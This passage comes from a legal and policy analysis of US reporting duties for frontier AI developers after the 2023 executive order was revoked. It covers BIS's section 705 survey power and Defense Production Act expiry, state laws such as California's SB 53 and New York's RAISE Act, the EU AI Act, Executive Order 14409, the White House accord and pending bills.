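BIS does not appear to have said what it did with the answers. The revocation did not permit BIS to publish them, because section 705 protects information "obtained under this section" and does not refer to the order. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, also forbids federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority. Neither January order directed BIS to destroy the answers, and federal agencies generally may not destroy records except on an approved schedule. The answers most likely remain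 in BIS's files.

The answers companies gave in early 2024 would be of little use by now, because the companies have since released, replaced or abandoned the models they described. If BIS wanted to survey developers again, it would first have to check that the government did not already have adequate data, and answers this old would hardly count as adequate.

### Two rules that Commerce never finished

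The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed quarterly reports in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which has the regulation identifier number (RIN) 0694-AJ55. BIS has apparently published neither a final rule nor a notice of withdrawal under that number. The lack of a withdrawal has almost no practical effect, because a proposed rule binds nobody and an agency may leave it unfinished.

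Federal law sets no general expiry date for proposed rules, so BIS could in principle still try to finalize this one. That would be a poor way to proceed, because the proposal took its purpose and several of its definitions from a revoked order, and the public commented on it in autumn 2024, before any publicly known model had passed the general threshold. A court might well find that BIS had to ask for comments again.

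BIS had 101 days between the end of the comment period and the revocation to issue a final rule. If it had done so, revoking the order would not by itself have repealed the rule. BIS would normally have had to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons. In the meantime, companies would still have had to send their quarterly emails, although BIS could have stopped sending questions in reply.

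The revocation removed only part of the legal basis for the cloud-provider rule of January 2024. The identity checks on foreign customers were based on President Trump's order of January 2021, which he did not revoke. The reports on those customers' training runs were based on the revoked 2023 order.

On 17 March 2025, President Trump reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House, as the statutes on emergency powers require. His letter, which the White House document reproduces, states that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama declared in 2015 "remains in effect". Commerce could therefore still finish the identity checks under the 2021 order. It would probably need a new instruction from the President to require the reports on training as well, because the old instruction was part of the revoked 2023 order. No final version of either requirement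 seems to have appeared, so American cloud companies do not have to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trains a large model.

### Asking again under section 705

The domestic reports would be easier to revive than the reports on foreign cloud customers, because BIS still holds the section 705 power under Executive Order 13603 of 2012, which did not depend on the 2023 order. Executive Order 14391 amended the 2012 order in March 2026, but it concerns energy supplies and does not affect that power.

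BIS still runs ordinary surveys. On 16 November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement from the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, that the department and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers. The two agencies want to find out what keeps additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, out of defense supply chains.

BIS could follow the same procedure for a new survey of AI developers without a new executive order or regulation. It would have to choose its own thresholds, since those in the 2023 order no longer apply. A permanent quarterly duty would take longer because it would need a regulation.

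### Expiry and renewal of the DPA

The main threat to the section 705 power has been expiry, because most of the DPA ends on a fixed date unless Congress extends it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. The second lapse began on 1 October 2025, a little over eight months after the revocation.

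| Step | Expiry date it set |
|---|---|
| Earlier law, in force at the revocation | 30 September 2025 |
| No renewal in time | Lapse from October to November 2025 |
| Stopgap law of November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Annual defense act of December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Stopgap law of September 2026 | 11 December 2026, very probably |
| DPA Modernization Act, still a bill | 30 September 2031 |

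The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives the extension in the annual defense act, and an earlier edition gives the one before it. The latest end date, 11 December 2026, is close to certain. A draft of the stopgap law in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) replaced 30 September with that date. President Trump signed the final law, H.R. 6500, in the first days of September, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities it extended. The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) confirms 11 December as the law's general end date.

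It is unclear what will happen after 11 December. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), a law firm's alert from late October, expected a large package of laws, another short extension into January or March 2027, or a mixture of the two, and did not rule out a partial government shutdown. The annual defense act, which renewed the DPA in December 2025, may not be available this time. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the Democrats' victory in both chambers has made that act's future uncertain.

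A longer renewal has support in the House. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 on 15 April, although the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August. The bill would let the President use the DPA's priorities power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Critics of the 2024 survey had wanted a similar limit on the demand for information, but the Congressional Research Service's summary mentions none for section 705, so a President could apparently still survey AI companies outside such emergencies.

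The bill would also require any federal agency with delegated DPA powers to report to an interagency committee and the official who manages the DPA's fund on its strategy for using those powers. This requirement would not cover the agencies' own models or clusters.

### The two years after expiry

Section 705 seems to cover a lapse of the DPA. It lets the President demand information while the Act "is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter". If the Act expired on 11 December 2026, these words would preserve the power until December 2028.

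The expiry clause suggests the opposite. As reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Termination of chapter*, it ends the part of the Act that contains section 705, except for three named sections, and section 705 is not one of them. An editorial note in the U.S. Code also refers readers of section 705 to that clause for the section's end date.

The government would argue that section 705 must outlast the Act, because otherwise the two years "thereafter" would be meaningless. That argument is strong, because judges try to give every phrase in a statute some effect and a specific rule usually prevails over a general one. A company would reply that Congress knew how to exempt sections from expiry, since it listed the exempt sections by number and left out section 705.

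Even on the government's reading, the power would be weaker after expiry. A demand for information has to be necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act, and after a lapse there is much less of the Act to administer. The two-year period appears only in subsection (a), which contains the power to ask and the right to seek a court order. The criminal penalties are in subsection (c), and the promise of confidentiality is in subsection (d). The government might therefore still be able to question a company but have no clear power to punish a refusal or promise the Act's confidentiality for an answer.

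Nobody seems to have tested any of this during the 2025 lapse. The law firm Haynes Boone addressed only contracts in its advice from that period, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. It told clients that agencies could not give new contracts priority over other customers' orders until Congress acted, but could arguably keep placing orders under existing ones. The renewal in November made the question about surveys moot for the time being.

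### State duties on large developers

California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it the next month. States enacted their current frontier AI laws only after the federal order was revoked. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the federal order's general threshold of more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations but, unlike the order, expressly counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes toward the total. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

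A large frontier developer in California has to do several things that the federal order had also wanted, in a different form:

- It publishes a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased model weights.
- It publishes a report when it deploys a new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessments.
- It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.
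- It reports a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The quarterly summary is the current requirement most similar to the notices that BIS proposed. BIS would have required companies to report a training run up to six months before it began. California requires them to summarize the risks of models they are already using, but does not ask for a schedule of future runs.

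SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, including to federal authorities, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. IAPS and others had asked BIS in 2024 for a way for company staff to report concerns.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and registration of developers begins in November 2026. Amendments in early 2026 brought the act close to California's law, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the revenue test. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has also enacted duties for large frontier developers.

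These laws apply to model developers, so they do not cover a company that only builds data centres and rents them out, however large its clusters. Suppose such a company completed a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Texas in 2026. At 16 bits and without sparsity, the cluster would perform about 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than four times the threshold in the proposed rule. That rule would have required the company to notify BIS, but the state laws do not require it to report anything. Its customers must report on their models but do not have to say where they trained them.

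Federal agencies are outside the state laws because the Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government's own activities unless Congress clearly consents. This exclusion is probably broader than the one in BIS's proposal. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the immunity also covers a federally owned facility performing a federal function, even if a private contractor runs it. A contractor runs El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, in California. If researchers there trained a model above 10²⁶ operations for the nuclear weapons programme, the contractor would have a good argument that SB 53 did not apply, even though the proposed federal rule probably would have.

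In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone cannot override a state statute, so developers have to comply with the state laws unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

American developers with customers in Europe have a further duty that is closer to the old federal one. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or after the company learns that it will. That is a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 order. The Commission can therefore learn of a large American training run in progress through a compulsory notice, but the US Commerce Department cannot. The European duty does not cover clusters, and the AI Act does not apply to models used exclusively for military,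 defense or national security purposes.

### The federal framework, the accord and export controls

In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model before release. Whether a model is covered depends on a classified test of its cyber capabilities, not on the amount of compute used to train it.

This addresses the concern of the Center for Data Innovation and others, who had objected to BIS's proposal on the grounds that compute is a poor measure of capability. A small model that can break into a power company's network matters more to national security than a huge one that cannot. Access to the model also gives the government better evidence than a questionnaire, since its own experts can test the model instead of relying on the company's account.

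The disadvantages come from the same choice. Under the framework, the government learns nothing about runs that companies are still planning, and a developer cannot predict how its model will do on a classified test whose contents it may not know. A test of cyber capability may also miss a model that is mainly dangerous in biology. Most importantly, developers can decline to take part, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so.

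On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it in court. An auditor may learn more about a company than BIS would have, but its first duty is to the company that hired it, and the accord gives no official the right to demand its findings.

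Neither the accord nor the June framework requires anyone to report a cluster. Nvidia, which signed the accord, knows better than almost anyone who buys chips in large numbers, but the accord is about how the companies govern themselves. The two documents also do not require agencies to report on their own models. The June framework describes federal officials as recipients of access.

In June 2026, Commerce issued a directive to Anthropic under export controls, the rules that govern which technology may leave the country or reach foreign nationals. These controls have their own statute, so Commerce did not need the DPA. Such a directive can bind a company much more tightly than a survey because it can restrict what the company does with its product. But it is addressed to one company and does not bind federal agencies, and it gives Commerce no regular information about what other developers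 are training or where the large clusters are.

### Bills and proposals for compulsory disclosure

Congress has not replaced the 2023 duties. The most direct attempt is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join an Energy Department testing programme and provide information about the models on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill goes well beyond section 4.2 of the order, under which a company could lawfully release a model however badly it performed in tests. The Senate has not passed the bill.

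In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed mandatory disclosure by frontier developers. The proposal came within weeks of the accord and disagrees with it about what voluntary promises can achieve. So far it has no legal effect on companies or agencies.

The table sets out where the main instruments stood in November 2026.

| Instrument | Compulsory? | What triggers it | Cluster reports? | Binds federal agencies? |
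|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 of the DPA | Yes, if BIS sends a survey | BIS's choice of recipients | Only if BIS asks | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Classified test of cyber capability | No | No duty to report their own models |
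| White House accord | No | A company's signature | No | No |
| Commerce's directive to Anthropic | Yes, for Anthropic | Export controls | No | No |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Not in force | More than 10²⁶ operations | No separate duty | Probably not |

### Burden, innovation and lost visibility

The Trump administration's main defence of the revocation, set out in a White House fact sheet of 23 January 2025, was that the Biden order had put unnecessarily burdensome requirements on companies and would stifle private innovation. This is arguable for the order as a whole, which contained dozens of instructions on subjects from civil rights to immigration, but the available figures give it little support in the case of the reports. BIS expected at most 15 respondents and 5,000 hours of work a year. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which thought quarterly reports unjustified, asked for annual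 ones. Its complaint was a reason to amend the proposed rule, but gave little reason to abandon it.

The burden would have grown, however. Epoch AI's projections imply many more respondents by 2030 unless BIS raised the threshold in time, which agencies are often slow to do. Defenders of the revocation can also argue that compulsory reporting leads naturally to licensing, and that a government which knows about every large training run will be tempted to start requiring approval for them. This is a political prediction, and neither the order nor section 705 would have allowed such a requirement. Still, the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal shows that some legislators would readily move from requiring reports to setting conditions on release.

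Doubt about the legal authority explains the revocation less well. No court had ruled against the survey, and the administration has been willing to read the DPA broadly. Thirteen months after the revocation, its officials were threatening to use the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, which requires a much bolder reading of the Act than the survey did.

The argument against the revocation is that the government lost information it would otherwise have received. Grok-3 was only weeks from release, so the duty ended at about the time companies would have begun to report on finished models as well as on plans.

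Some of the lost information is easy to replace from public sources. Large data centres are visible from the air, need planning permission and a lot of electricity, and often feature in their owners' publicity. Epoch AI has estimated the computing power of several from public evidence, so an official could get a rough list of American clusters without using section 705. But outsiders cannot observe plans for training runs, unpublished test results, or who holds a copy of the weights. Before the June framework, the federal government had no general means of learning about these except by asking companies, which were free to refuse.

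Executive Order 14409 is some evidence that the loss mattered, because it set up a voluntary scheme for learning about powerful models within 17 months of the same administration ending a compulsory one. Supporters of the new scheme may argue that it is better targeted, and for cyber capability they are probably right. But the government could have had both. A short compulsory notice before training does not interfere with a thorough voluntary test before release, and testers would have learned from it which models to expect.
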